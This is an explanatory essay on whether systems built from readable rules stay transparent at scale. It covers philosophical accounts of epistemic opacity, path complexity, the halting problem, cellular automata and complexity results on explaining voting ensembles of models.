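# Glass-Box and Black-Box Systems: Whether Readable Rules Stay Readable at Scale

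## What makes a system a glass box or a black box

A glass-box system, also called a white box, is one whose rules and internal steps are open to inspection. A black-box system is one that people know only by its inputs and outputs, because its inside is hidden or because nobody can follow it. The term black box spread from radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded that field, defined both black box and white box in a footnote to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). His black box is an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input but whose structure the engineer need not know. His white box is a similar apparatus in which the engineer has built the relation between input and output according to a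 plan. In software, black-box testers compare a program's outputs with the expected outputs without consulting its code, while white-box testers read the code to choose their tests.

Wiener defines a white box as an apparatus that somebody built to a plan. A person who has the plan may still be unable to predict what the apparatus will do next. A bank or a tax office can run on software in which every line is a rule that a trained reader understands, with no secret parts and nothing learned from data. Whether that software is still readable as a whole once it is large, fast and connected to other software depends a good deal on what "readable" means.

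### Four senses of transparency

People who call a system transparent may mean any of four things.

- *Traceable*: someone can recover every step of a past run from records.
- *Surveyable*: a person can check all the steps that matter in the time available.
- *Predictable*: a person can work out what the system will do before it does it.
- *Understandable*: a person can say why the system acted as it did, and what change would have altered the result.

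Suppose a lender decides applications by three rules:

1. If yearly income is below £20,000, refuse.
2. If debts exceed 40% of yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £13,500. Her debts are 45% of her income, so the lender refuses her under rule 2. The decision is traceable if the lender's log shows that rule 1 did not apply and that the ratio in rule 2 was 45%. It is surveyable because a clerk can check three rules in under a minute. It was predictable because the applicant could have calculated the ratio at home. It is also understandable. She owed too much for her income, and if she had first paid off £1,500, the ratio would have been exactly 40% and the lender would have approved her.

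In a system this small, the four senses coincide, which is probably why people often use one word for all of them. After a small change, the system can fit some senses but not others. If the lender adds a rule to stop lending once the day's approvals reach £1 million, the applicant can no longer predict her result, because it now depends on a running total she cannot see. That total is part of the system's state, meaning the stored values the rules act on at a given moment. The log still shows what happened, and the explanation ("the day's money had run out") is as clear as before.

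If a million people apply in one day under the same three rules, each decision is still easy to explain, but the run as a whole is no longer surveyable. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each decision would need about 116 days without a break to check them all.

Traceability can also exist where the other senses are weak. An aircraft's flight recorder, confusingly also called a black box, helps investigators work backwards from a crash. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses it as his example of a device that helps people learn from failure. He adds that the recordings are by no means decisive, and that investigators often also have to reassemble the recovered parts of the aircraft.

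### Humphreys on epistemic opacity

Much of the philosophical work on this subject starts from Paul Humphreys's writing on computer simulations in science. In 2004 he called many simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". Under his more general 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to ever know them all.

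Both definitions are relative to a person, and the ordinary one is also relative to a time. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro concludes from this that opacity comes in degrees. A process that is opaque to someone on Monday may be transparent to them on Friday, after some study, and the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another on the same day. If the opacity is essential, a given person can reduce it only so far. San Pedro also points out that the definitions apply to processes, so an algorithm or equation is not opaque in itself, though a particular process that involves it may be. This matters a lot for rule-based systems, because a rule book can be perfectly clear while a run of it is opaque.

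In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reads "essentially" to mean that opacity is essential to the extent that real people have no realistic means of overcoming the constraints they face. The word can mislead because, on this reading, knowing the elements doesn't have to be logically impossible.

Humphreys also described the opposite condition, transparency. In the 2004 passage that Greif quotes, it is the ability to break the process between inputs and outputs into modular steps, each of them "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with the others". In the loan example, someone who accepts each rule individually still has to check that the three in combination give every applicant exactly one answer, and that their order does no harm. This is trivial with three rules, but as rules are added, the work of checking combinations grows much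 faster than the work of checking each rule.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition leaves unsettled what the "relevant elements" are and what it takes to know them. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, they are clearly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know something about each. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation may not be opaque in Humphreys's sense.

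The lender with a million applicants faces the same ambiguity. Its system has three elements if we count the rules, but may have millions if we count each time a rule is applied. The right count seems to depend on the task. A legislator asking whether the policy is fair can work from the three rules, while an auditor looking for a single wrong refusal needs the individual decisions.

Beisbart discusses a repair that Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018. They defined a process as opaque to a person who lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of its justification. They took the idea of surveying from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who in 1979 called a mathematical proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. His test case was the proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check a property of more than 1,000 configurations. The repair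 escapes the dilemma because nobody can check the whole of a long computation by hand, however it is divided into steps.

Beisbart still finds this too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Durán and Formanek in effect describe a failure of surveyability, and Beisbart adds a failure of understanding. A system could well have only one of these failures, since people can understand why a climate model shows warming without checking its arithmetic.

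### How Lipton and Creel divide transparency

Computer scientists have their own divisions, which only partly match the four senses. The most widely used is probably the one in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which concerns models that a machine fits to data.

Lipton's first notion is simulatability, which means that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This combines surveyability with predictability, and it limits the model's size. Lipton notes that the limit may apply either to the size of the whole model or to the work of a single prediction, and these can differ greatly. For example, a decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions. A full tree with twenty levels has over a million end points, but any one applicant answers only twenty questions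 to reach hers. Her own decision is easy to follow even though nobody can hold the whole tree in mind.

Lipton therefore concludes that rule-based systems, linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks human limits restrict the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Practitioners seem to accept the point about size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

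Decomposability is Lipton's term for a model in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a decision tree might contain the test "diastolic blood pressure over 150", which any doctor can read. Lipton warns against trusting this property blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Someone who looks only at that weight can therefore misinterpret it, even if they read the number correctly.

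Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, applies to the learning procedure: for a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. This has little bearing on rules that people write by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* follows Lipton's scheme but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical steps from input to output can all be inspected, which is close to the plain meaning of "glass box".

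In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed another three-way division, this time for computational systems in general. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises it, functional transparency is knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowing how programmers implemented it in code, and run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran, including the hardware and input data. Publishing the loan program's source code gives outsiders structural transparency, but it doesn't show them what the running total was at 3 p.m. last Tuesday. Run transparency is close to traceability, but it requires more than a log of rules, because a faulty machine or a corrupted input file can make correct code produce a wrong answer.

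Greif reports that the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. A reader can fully understand how the 40% threshold operates without knowing why lending should become unsafe at 40%.

### Secrecy, training and scale

A system can be unreadable to someone for reasons unrelated to its complexity. In an often-cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the rules to itself. The second is what she called technical illiteracy, where the rules are available but the person never learned to read code. The third is the scale and workings of the algorithms themselves, which produce opacity even when the rules are public and the reader is an expert.

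*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) builds on Burrell to distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because users lack the skills to understand them, from systems that are opaque in principle, which perhaps no human can understand, including their developers.

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that the remedy for opacity depends on its source. Disclosure removes secrecy, and illiteracy can be overcome by training people or hiring those already trained, but neither remedy does much about scale. A regulator who orders a firm to publish ten million lines of code deals only with secrecy. The claim about readable rules is interesting only for opacity from scale, so a fair test has to assume open rules and competent readers.

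The accounts above all explain opacity by what some person lacks. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning cannot be explained this way, because it does not arise from people's limits or respond to changes in them. He calls such cases agent-neutral or agent-independent.

Among rule systems, a run whose intermediate values nobody stored seems a clear example of opacity that doesn't depend on the reader. If the lender wipes its records and its running total every night, no reader, however skilled, can tell from the system whether it was right to refuse somebody last Tuesday. Someone who holds to Humphreys's definition could answer that this is opacity relative to everybody, so the dispute may be partly about words. In practice, though, if Alvarado is right, only a change to the system would help in these cases, not better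 readers.

### The argument from parts to whole

The belief that readable rules make a readable system is seldom written out. It seems to rest on something like this:

1. Each rule is transparent.
2. The system is nothing but rules and the connections between them.
3. So the system is transparent.

Greif considers it naive to expect computer models to be prime examples of transparency just because digital computation is precise and determinate and its basic operations are simple and uniform. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, repeats the remark that some technically transparent systems are so complex that in practice they might as well be black boxes.

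The argument may commit the fallacy of composition, which is to infer that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. This inference works for some properties but not others. A floor made entirely of blue tiles is blue, but a floor made entirely of square tiles can be L-shaped. We therefore have to ask whether transparency carries over from parts to whole, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all four senses of the word.

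Traceability is probably the property most likely to carry over from the parts to the whole system. If every part keeps a complete log, and the logs share a clock and record what passes between the parts, then together they form a log of the whole. Surveyability need not carry over, because the time needed to check each part adds up. At a minute per rule, checking 10,000 rules takes about four working weeks. Humphreys's account also requires the steps to be acceptable in combination, and 10,000 rules form nearly 50 million pairs. At a minute per pair, checking them would take some 95 years of nonstop work and would still miss any problem that needs three rules to arise. Most pairs in a real system never interact, so a reviewer could skip them, but only if the reviewer can tell which pairs they are.

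A defender of the argument can tighten its premises. Suppose premise 1 means that someone knows what each part does with every input it could receive, and premise 2 supplies every connection. The behaviour of a deterministic system can then be deduced from its starting values and inputs, so talk of mysterious "emergence" is out of place here. But this only shows that the system is transparent to a reader with unlimited time and memory. Humphreys's definitions raise the question of whether it is also transparent to a person with a deadline.

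The starting values in that defence also show that premise 2 does not fully describe a running system. Rules act on state, which is neither a rule nor a connection. For example, the lender's daily limit can be stated in one short sentence, but its effect on an applicant depends on everybody who applied before her.

### Size, speed and interconnection

Three pressures tend to make a system unreadable as a whole, even when its individual rules are readable. They usually occur together in real systems, but each can occur without the others, and each seems to reduce transparency in a different sense.

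*Size* is the number of rules in a system and the number of states it can be in. Nobody will read all of a price list with a million lines, but anyone can look up a line and understand it. States are harder to deal with because their number multiplies. Twenty stored yes/no values allow over a million states, and each additional value doubles that number. The number of possible routes through a program can grow in the same way.

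*Speed* is the number of steps the system takes in the time a person needs to examine one. The three-rule lender would be small but fast if it handled a million applications a second. Humphreys, in a passage that San Pedro quotes, attributes opacity partly to computations that are "so fast and so complex" that no group of humans can in practice reproduce them. Schliesser characterises opacity as the inability of whoever has to decide or answer for the result to survey the steps in a timely manner. By that definition, a run that was opaque to an operator with six seconds may be transparent to an investigator with six months, since speed alone leaves the log intact.

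*Interconnection* is the degree to which the output or state of one part affects others. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) uses it to define a complex system as one with many interdependent components, whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the properties of the individual components alone. People's behaviour can also connect parts of a system. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, and that the credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings. The more clearly applicants understand such a rule, the more it changes the data it receives.

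Two lenders are enough to show the effect. Each uses the three loan rules and a fourth, which is to refuse anyone the other lender has refused in the past 30 days. Lender A refuses our applicant because of her debts. She pays them off within the week and applies to lender B on day 20, which refuses her because A did. On day 40 she returns to A, which refuses her because B did. This continues for as long as she alternates between them every 20 days. Neither rule book contains a permanent ban, every refusal is traceable, and each lender can give a true reason for its own. Someone with both rule books would spot the loop in a few minutes and tell her to wait until more than 30 days after her last refusal. With fifty lenders and fifty different waiting periods, working out what to tell her would take much longer.

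## Proofs about what simple rules can do

Advising an applicant about fifty lenders is hard because so many sequences of refusals and waits are possible. Programs have the same problem. At each if-then statement a program can go one of two ways, and its *path complexity* is the number of routes execution can take through it. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, used this count to argue that nobody can know how errors are distributed in most of the software scientists rely on. If they are right, even a program of a few hundred lines is opaque in an important respect, however clear each line is.

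### Counting the paths through a program

Their argument has four steps.

1. In science without software, researchers can usually estimate errors by sampling. They draw a random sample, often of about 100 cases, and infer from it how errors are distributed in the whole population.
2. This inference is valid only if the errors form what probability theory calls a random variable. General-purpose programming languages don't guarantee that they do, because of the role that if-then statements play in them.
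3. Without sampling, the only known way to find out how a program's errors are distributed is to test every path.
4. Any program longer than about 300 lines has too many paths to test, so the distribution of its errors is unknowable.

Software has, on average, about one two-way branch for every ten lines. Each branch doubles the number of paths, so a program of M lines has about 2^(M/10) paths. A 1,000-line program, which is very short for scientific software, has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Symons and Horner calculate that testing them all at one per second would take about 10^13 lifetimes of the universe.

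Symons and Horner equate their 300-line threshold with roughly 10^8 paths and five to ten years of testing, but their own formula gives 2^30 paths, or about 10^9, which would take 34 years to test at one path a second. The error does little harm to their argument, because the number of paths grows so fast with program length that a program with 10^8 paths is only about 35 lines shorter.

Step 2 looks much weaker. A random variable is a function that assigns a number to each outcome of a random process, and that function can have any number of if-then cases. Suppose an auditor picks loan decisions at random from last year's files and marks each one 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The mark is a random variable, however the program reached its decisions. If she checks 3,000 decisions and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of last year's decisions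 were wrong, no matter how many paths the program has.

Sampling has a different limit. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that a statistical estimate of this kind holds only for the mix of cases the testers drew from. It may have little to do with how often the program fails after delivery or how many errors it contains. Our auditor learns how often the lender went wrong last year, but not where the faults are or what will happen when an unusual applicant turns up. In their later chapter *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2017), Symons and Horner make a related point, that a sample may miss a part of the program that behaves unlike the rest. They seem right that sampling can't show where all the errors are, even if their technical reason is doubtful.

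### Path count and opacity

A program can have a large number of paths and still be easy to understand. For example, a program might process a form with 100 tick boxes, using one line and a separate running total for each box. The first line adds £5 to total 1 if box 1 is ticked, the second adds £8 to total 2 if box 2 is ticked, and so on. This program has 2^100 paths, as many as the 1,000-line program above. But anyone who reads its 100 lines knows what it will do with any form, because no line uses a value that another line has changed.

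Testers can use this too. Watson and McCabe use a different measure, cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976. It equals e − n + 2, where n is the number of points in a diagram of the program's flow and e is the number of connections between them. A short program for finding greatest common divisors, with 15 connections and 14 points, scores 3. The score is also the smallest number of paths that can be added and subtracted to build all the others. The tick-box program scores 101, which corresponds to one run with no ticks and one run for each box ticked alone. Because the effects of the boxes add up, testers can work out from those 101 runs what happens on all 10^30 paths. They could work out much less if the boxes shared a total and later lines tested its value.

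Symons and Horner set aside trivial programs, such as one that repeats a single instruction, as unrepresentative of useful software. They might say the same about the tick boxes, but tax forms and price lists contain long stretches much like them.

The opposite case is a rule usually credited to the mathematician Lothar Collatz, who worked on such problems in the 1930s. If a positive whole number is even, the rule halves it; if it is odd, the rule triples it and adds one. Starting from 6 and repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for every number up to beyond 10^20, and in 2019 Terence Tao proved that almost all starting numbers, in a precise statistical sense, fall to values that are tiny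 compared with where they began. Nobody seems to have produced an accepted proof for every number, although the rule has only two branches and mathematicians have had more than eighty years to study it.

If each repetition of a loop counts as another choice, a Collatz program has an unlimited number of paths. So does a program that subtracts 1 from its input until it reaches 0, which a child can follow.

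A high path count is not sufficient for opacity, and it isn't necessary either, because some procedures without any branches are hard to understand. SHA-256 turns a file into a short digital fingerprint, using rules the US government published more than twenty years ago. For messages of a given short length, it always performs the same operations in the same order, so it has exactly one path. An engineer can compute the fingerprint of any message, but nobody has published a practical way to find a message that gives a chosen fingerprint. People therefore can't say how to change the input to get a different result that they want, which is much of what makes a system understandable. The Collatz rule is opaque for another reason, which is that it is hard to predict. Every step from 27 is easy to check, but nobody can say in advance what all numbers will do.

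### Angius's comment and the later replies

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, shares Symons and Horner's main argument but denies that it separates software from the rest of science. Physicists can't test a law in every situation it covers either, so they infer it from a limited number of instances, much as a tester judges a program from a limited number of paths. Even after someone proves that a model of a program is correct, they still have to check whether the program matches the model, just as physicists have to check their models against nature.

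The comparison seems fair, but reasoning from tested cases to the ones in between is less safe for programs than for beams. A beam that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will also hold 11, but a program that works for inputs of 10 and 12 may fail on 11 because it has a separate branch for that value.

Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, discuss two kinds of tool that Angius had offered as counterexamples. Static analysers look for errors in code without running it. Model checkers search a mathematical model of a program for states that would break a stated requirement. Horner and Symons agree that both work within their domains, but answer that static analysers can't account for values available only when the program runs, and that a model checker's result is about the model. They also phrase their thesis more carefully, claiming that no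 *known* method characterises the errors *in general*, meaning over all cases of interest. Even if that is true, somebody could know everything that matters about one particular program of 10,000 lines.

In the same reply they describe path complexity as an objective constraint that doesn't depend on the user, close to what Alvarado calls agent-neutral opacity. Symons and Horner developed this idea in 2017 by imagining a tester limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the lifetime of the universe. Even if each test took no longer than light takes to travel a metre, testing the 1,000-line program would still take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe. A million-line program has around 10^30,000 paths, while the known universe has fewer than 10^100 fundamental particles. They argue that running tests in parallel doesn't remove the limit, because someone still has to collect the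 results in one place.

These figures are a good reason not to rely on exhaustive testing, but they don't show that the program is beyond understanding, since the reader of the tick-box program doesn't read it path by path. Newman, in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2016), blames the opacity of simulations on developers' poor engineering practice rather than on human limits.

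*Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) provides some of the best evidence that a large number of cases doesn't by itself make a system impossible to verify. It reports that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. States are not the same as paths, but checking that many states one by one would be as hopeless as testing paths one by one. Model checkers succeed where they can treat huge numbers of cases together.

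The 2019 paper also contains a new proof that no verification method can finish in finite time for every program and specification. It uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic which implies that the usual axioms of arithmetic fit infinitely many different mathematical structures. Symons and Horner argue that verifying a program that must do arithmetic requires checking each of these structures separately, which would take forever because each check takes some time. A reviewer objected that most of the structures contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, which engineers don't have in mind when they ask for arithmetic. Symons and Horner reply that a specification could in principle include these extra numbers, and they offer a variant of the proof meant to avoid them.

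The assumption that each structure needs its own check seems more doubtful than either side of that exchange suggests. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers infinitely many pairs, and a proof about a program can likewise cover infinitely many cases.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A much older and less disputed limit dates from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer some questions about programs, even with unlimited time. The best-known one is whether a program will ever stop when it runs on a given input.

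1. We could use the checker to write a program called D, which takes the text of any program as its input.
2. D runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker's answer is yes, D enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
4. Now we give D its own text. If the checker's answer is that D stops, D runs forever. If the answer is that D runs forever, D stops.

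The checker is wrong about D either way, so no such checker can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Take any property of a program's behaviour, meaning of the outputs it gives for its inputs, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. (Properties of the text, such as its length, don't count.)

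The proof turns each such question into the halting problem. For example, suppose a method could decide whether any given program ever approves a loan. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P in the background and then approves a loan. The new program approves a loan only if P stops, so our method would solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

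Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out only a general method for predicting what every program will do. Programs remain traceable, because any run up to the present is a finite list of steps that someone could record. Past decisions can also still be explained. If the lender's log shows that the applicant was refused under rule 2, the reason for the refusal is clear.

Neither theorem strictly applies to physical computers, because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so an observer could in principle find out which by watching it run. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, so this is impractical for most purposes.

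### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

These limits can apply even to short rules. One of the simplest examples is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a complete rule book has eight lines, and there are 256 possible rule books. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied them in the 1980s and gave each one a number.

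Under Rule 110, a cell becomes white if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white, or if all three cells are black. Otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook, who had worked as Wolfram's research assistant, proved that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. He published the proof in 2004. In Cook's construction, small patterns travel along the row carrying data, and their collisions perform the steps of the computation. The row has to be infinitely long, with a repeating background. No method can therefore decide, for every such starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

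John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, is a two-dimensional cellular automaton. Each cell of a square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Life is also universal, so no algorithm can determine for every finite starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Both systems are about as traceable as a system can be, because the colour of every cell follows from a few cells one step earlier. But the full explanation of a single cell gets long. In Rule 110, the colour of a cell after 1,000 steps can depend on about a million earlier cell colours, and checking one per second would take a person nearly twelve days. Universality doesn't cause this, since any rule that uses three cells at each step gives the same count.

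Some starting patterns are easy to predict even when the rules are universal. In Life, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, so anyone can work out where a lone glider will be after a million steps without running the simulation.

### Irreducibility and weak emergence

We can predict the glider's future without simulating every step. In a 1985 paper, Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no way to find its outcome with substantially less work than going through its steps.

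Rule 90, another of the 256 rule books, is as short as Rule 110 but allows a large shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, so a forecaster only has to look at two cells. We therefore can't tell much about whether a shortcut exists from the length of a rule book or the clarity of its lines.

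Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is a P-complete problem. Computer scientists doubt that problems in this class can be sped up dramatically, even with a huge number of processors working in parallel. This gives reason to doubt that a shortcut exists, but doesn't prove that there is none. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram claimed more broadly that irreducibility is common among systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, but this remains a conjecture.

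An irreducible process can still be predicted in two ways. One is to run a copy on a faster machine. A copy of a lender's system might get through a day's queue in a minute, provided that it starts from the same state and receives the same applications. The other is to predict something less detailed. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells with single cells and looked for simpler rules that described the blocks. They found such rules for many of the 256 automata, including at least one universal one. Some of the simpler rules were predictable even though the originals were not. This kind of prediction loses detail, so a bank may be able to forecast its monthly approval rate but not the outcome for one applicant.

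The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in his 1997 paper *Weak Emergence* to define "emergence" without any mystery. On his definition, a large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the conditions under which they operate, but only by simulation. The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Life, is an example. It grows and scatters debris for 1,103 steps, then settles into still and repeating shapes, along with some gliders that fly away. Life's two rules determine all of this, but no one is known to have derived the outcome from the rules without running the pattern.

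Weak emergence rules out predicting a system's behavior by reasoning from its rules alone. An investigator can still trace the behavior and understand it in at least a long-winded way, because the simulation shows how each stage produced the next and the investigator can change one cell and run it again. Prediction also becomes easy once someone has run the simulation, since others can look up the result, as anyone can now do for the R-pentomino. This fits Humphreys's point that opacity is relative to a person and a time. Past results are less useful for predicting a system that never encounters the same state twice.

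### From all programs to a particular program

Turing's and Rice's theorems show that no single method can answer certain questions for all programs, but they leave open what can be found out about a particular one. Similarly, Conway proved in 1972 that no method can determine what happens to every starting number under every rule in a class that includes Collatz's. His result doesn't show that the Collatz conjecture itself is unprovable.

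The busy beaver problem shows how far people can get case by case. The problem is to find which of the simple computers that Turing defined, among those with a given number of internal states, runs longest before stopping. With five states, the rule book has only ten lines, but there are more than 16 trillion possible rule books. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished sorting all of them into those that stop and those that don't, and confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof. The longest run that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. That same year, its contributors found a six-state machine, with only two more lines in its rule book, and could not determine whether it stops because that depends on an unanswered question much like Collatz's.

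Designers can also choose rules to which these theorems don't apply. The three loan rules contain no open-ended loop, so a program that applies them always stops. If incomes and debts can take only finitely many values, a computer can in principle answer any question about the program's decisions by trying every case, though this could take impractically long for a larger set of rules.

Symons and Horner note in their 2014 paper that designers of typical pacemakers keep the software's path complexity very low because they must be able to test every path. In their 2017 chapter, they describe how users of model checkers restrict the programming language to keep the number of states manageable. They consider this a harsh tradeoff, because such a language can't express everything a computer can do. A bank or a tax office may lose little by it, since its rules rarely need that much expressive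 power.

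## Proofs about combining readable parts

Even where the halting problem doesn't apply, trying every case can take longer than anyone can wait. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Roughly, a problem counts as *fast* to solve if doubling the input multiplies the time by a fixed amount, such as four or eight, and as impractical for large inputs if each extra item doubles the time.

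For many problems, nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists. The best-known examples are the NP-complete problems, where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer but may need a very long time to find one. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Below, a problem is *hard* if it is at least as difficult as these, so a hardness result rules out a fast method only if that belief is correct.

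Researchers have used this measure to compare single readable parts with combinations of those parts, both for models that vote and for banks that owe each other money.

### Measuring interpretability by computing time

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a formal measure now called *computational interpretability*. By this measure, a type of model is interpretable if a computer can quickly work out explanations of its results. The models they consider turn a list of yes/no facts into a yes/no decision, and they illustrate explanations with an imaginary journal whose software rejects a paper.

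- *The smallest change that would reverse the decision.* The author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- *A sufficient reason*, which is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. The journal might reject every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- *The share of similar cases that succeed.* The journal might accept only one in 20 of the papers that don't cite it.

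The first two make a decision understandable. Anyone can recover the steps of a single decision by running the model again, so traceability is not at risk here.

Under the loan rules, an income of £15,000 is a sufficient reason for refusal by itself, because rule 1 requires refusal whatever the applicant owes. For the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £13,500, neither figure is sufficient alone, so the smallest sufficient reason contains both.

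Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees with linear models, which add up points for each fact and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast for a linear model. A computer ranks the facts by how much each contributed to the result, then selects them in that order until the remaining facts could not reverse the result, whatever their values.

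For a decision tree, the same task is NP-complete. The tests on the path to an applicant's end point already form a sufficient reason, but some of them may not matter. A tree might first test whether she owns a home and then apply the same income test on both branches, with the same results. Her path includes home ownership, though only income affects the outcome. A computer can quickly discard needless facts one at a time, but the remaining list isn't always the shortest possible.

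Computing the exact share of similar cases that succeed is fast for trees and hard for linear models, although a computer can quickly approximate it closely. So neither type is more interpretable on every question.

### Models that vote

An *ensemble* is a set of models that decides by vote, sometimes with some votes weighted more than others. Random forests, for example, are ensembles of decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared single models with ensembles on five questions. The last concerns Shapley values, which use a fixed formula to divide the credit for a result among the facts.

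| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the result? | fast | hard | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | hard | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | harder still | fast | harder still |
| What share of similar cases succeeds? | fast | hard | hard | hard |
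| How much credit does each fact deserve? | fast | hard | hard | hard |

Voting is about the simplest way to combine models, but it still makes every fast entry hard. The first four entries for "many trees" are in the same complexity classes that Barceló and colleagues found for a single neural network. By this measure, a large set of voting decision trees is no easier to explain than a neural network, the standard example of a black box. Voting doesn't make neural networks harder to explain, because a computer can quickly merge several of them into one larger network that gives the same results.

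Bassan and colleagues prove that keeping each member small doesn't avoid the problem in general. All five questions stay hard even if no member exceeds some fixed size, as long as the number of members can grow.

### Two points systems and a subset-sum problem

Combining just two linear models can make the result hard to read. Suppose a form has four boxes, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points, and a charity gives a grant to anyone who satisfies two rules. Rule A requires a total of at least 12, and rule B requires at most 12.

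Each rule is easy to satisfy alone. Ticking every box scores 29 and passes A, while ticking none scores 0 and passes B. To pass both, an applicant needs exactly 12 points. The 16 ways of filling in the form give totals of 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24, 26 and 29, so nobody can get a grant.

The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target, and it is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues base their proof on it, using the opposites of rules A and B. In their version, one model votes yes if the total is at most 11, the other votes yes if it is at least 13, and a tie counts as yes. Only a total of 12 fails, because it gets no votes and every other total gets one of the two.

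Suppose an applicant ticks nothing and succeeds. With these weights, the complete explanation is that everybody succeeds, so no fact about her made any difference. But knowing this requires knowing that no selection adds up to 12.

If the designers lower both thresholds by one, the form with only the 3-point and 8-point boxes ticked totals 11 and fails. Our applicant still succeeds, but the explanation changes. Leaving the 3-point box empty is now a sufficient reason for her success, and ticking two particular boxes would reverse the result.

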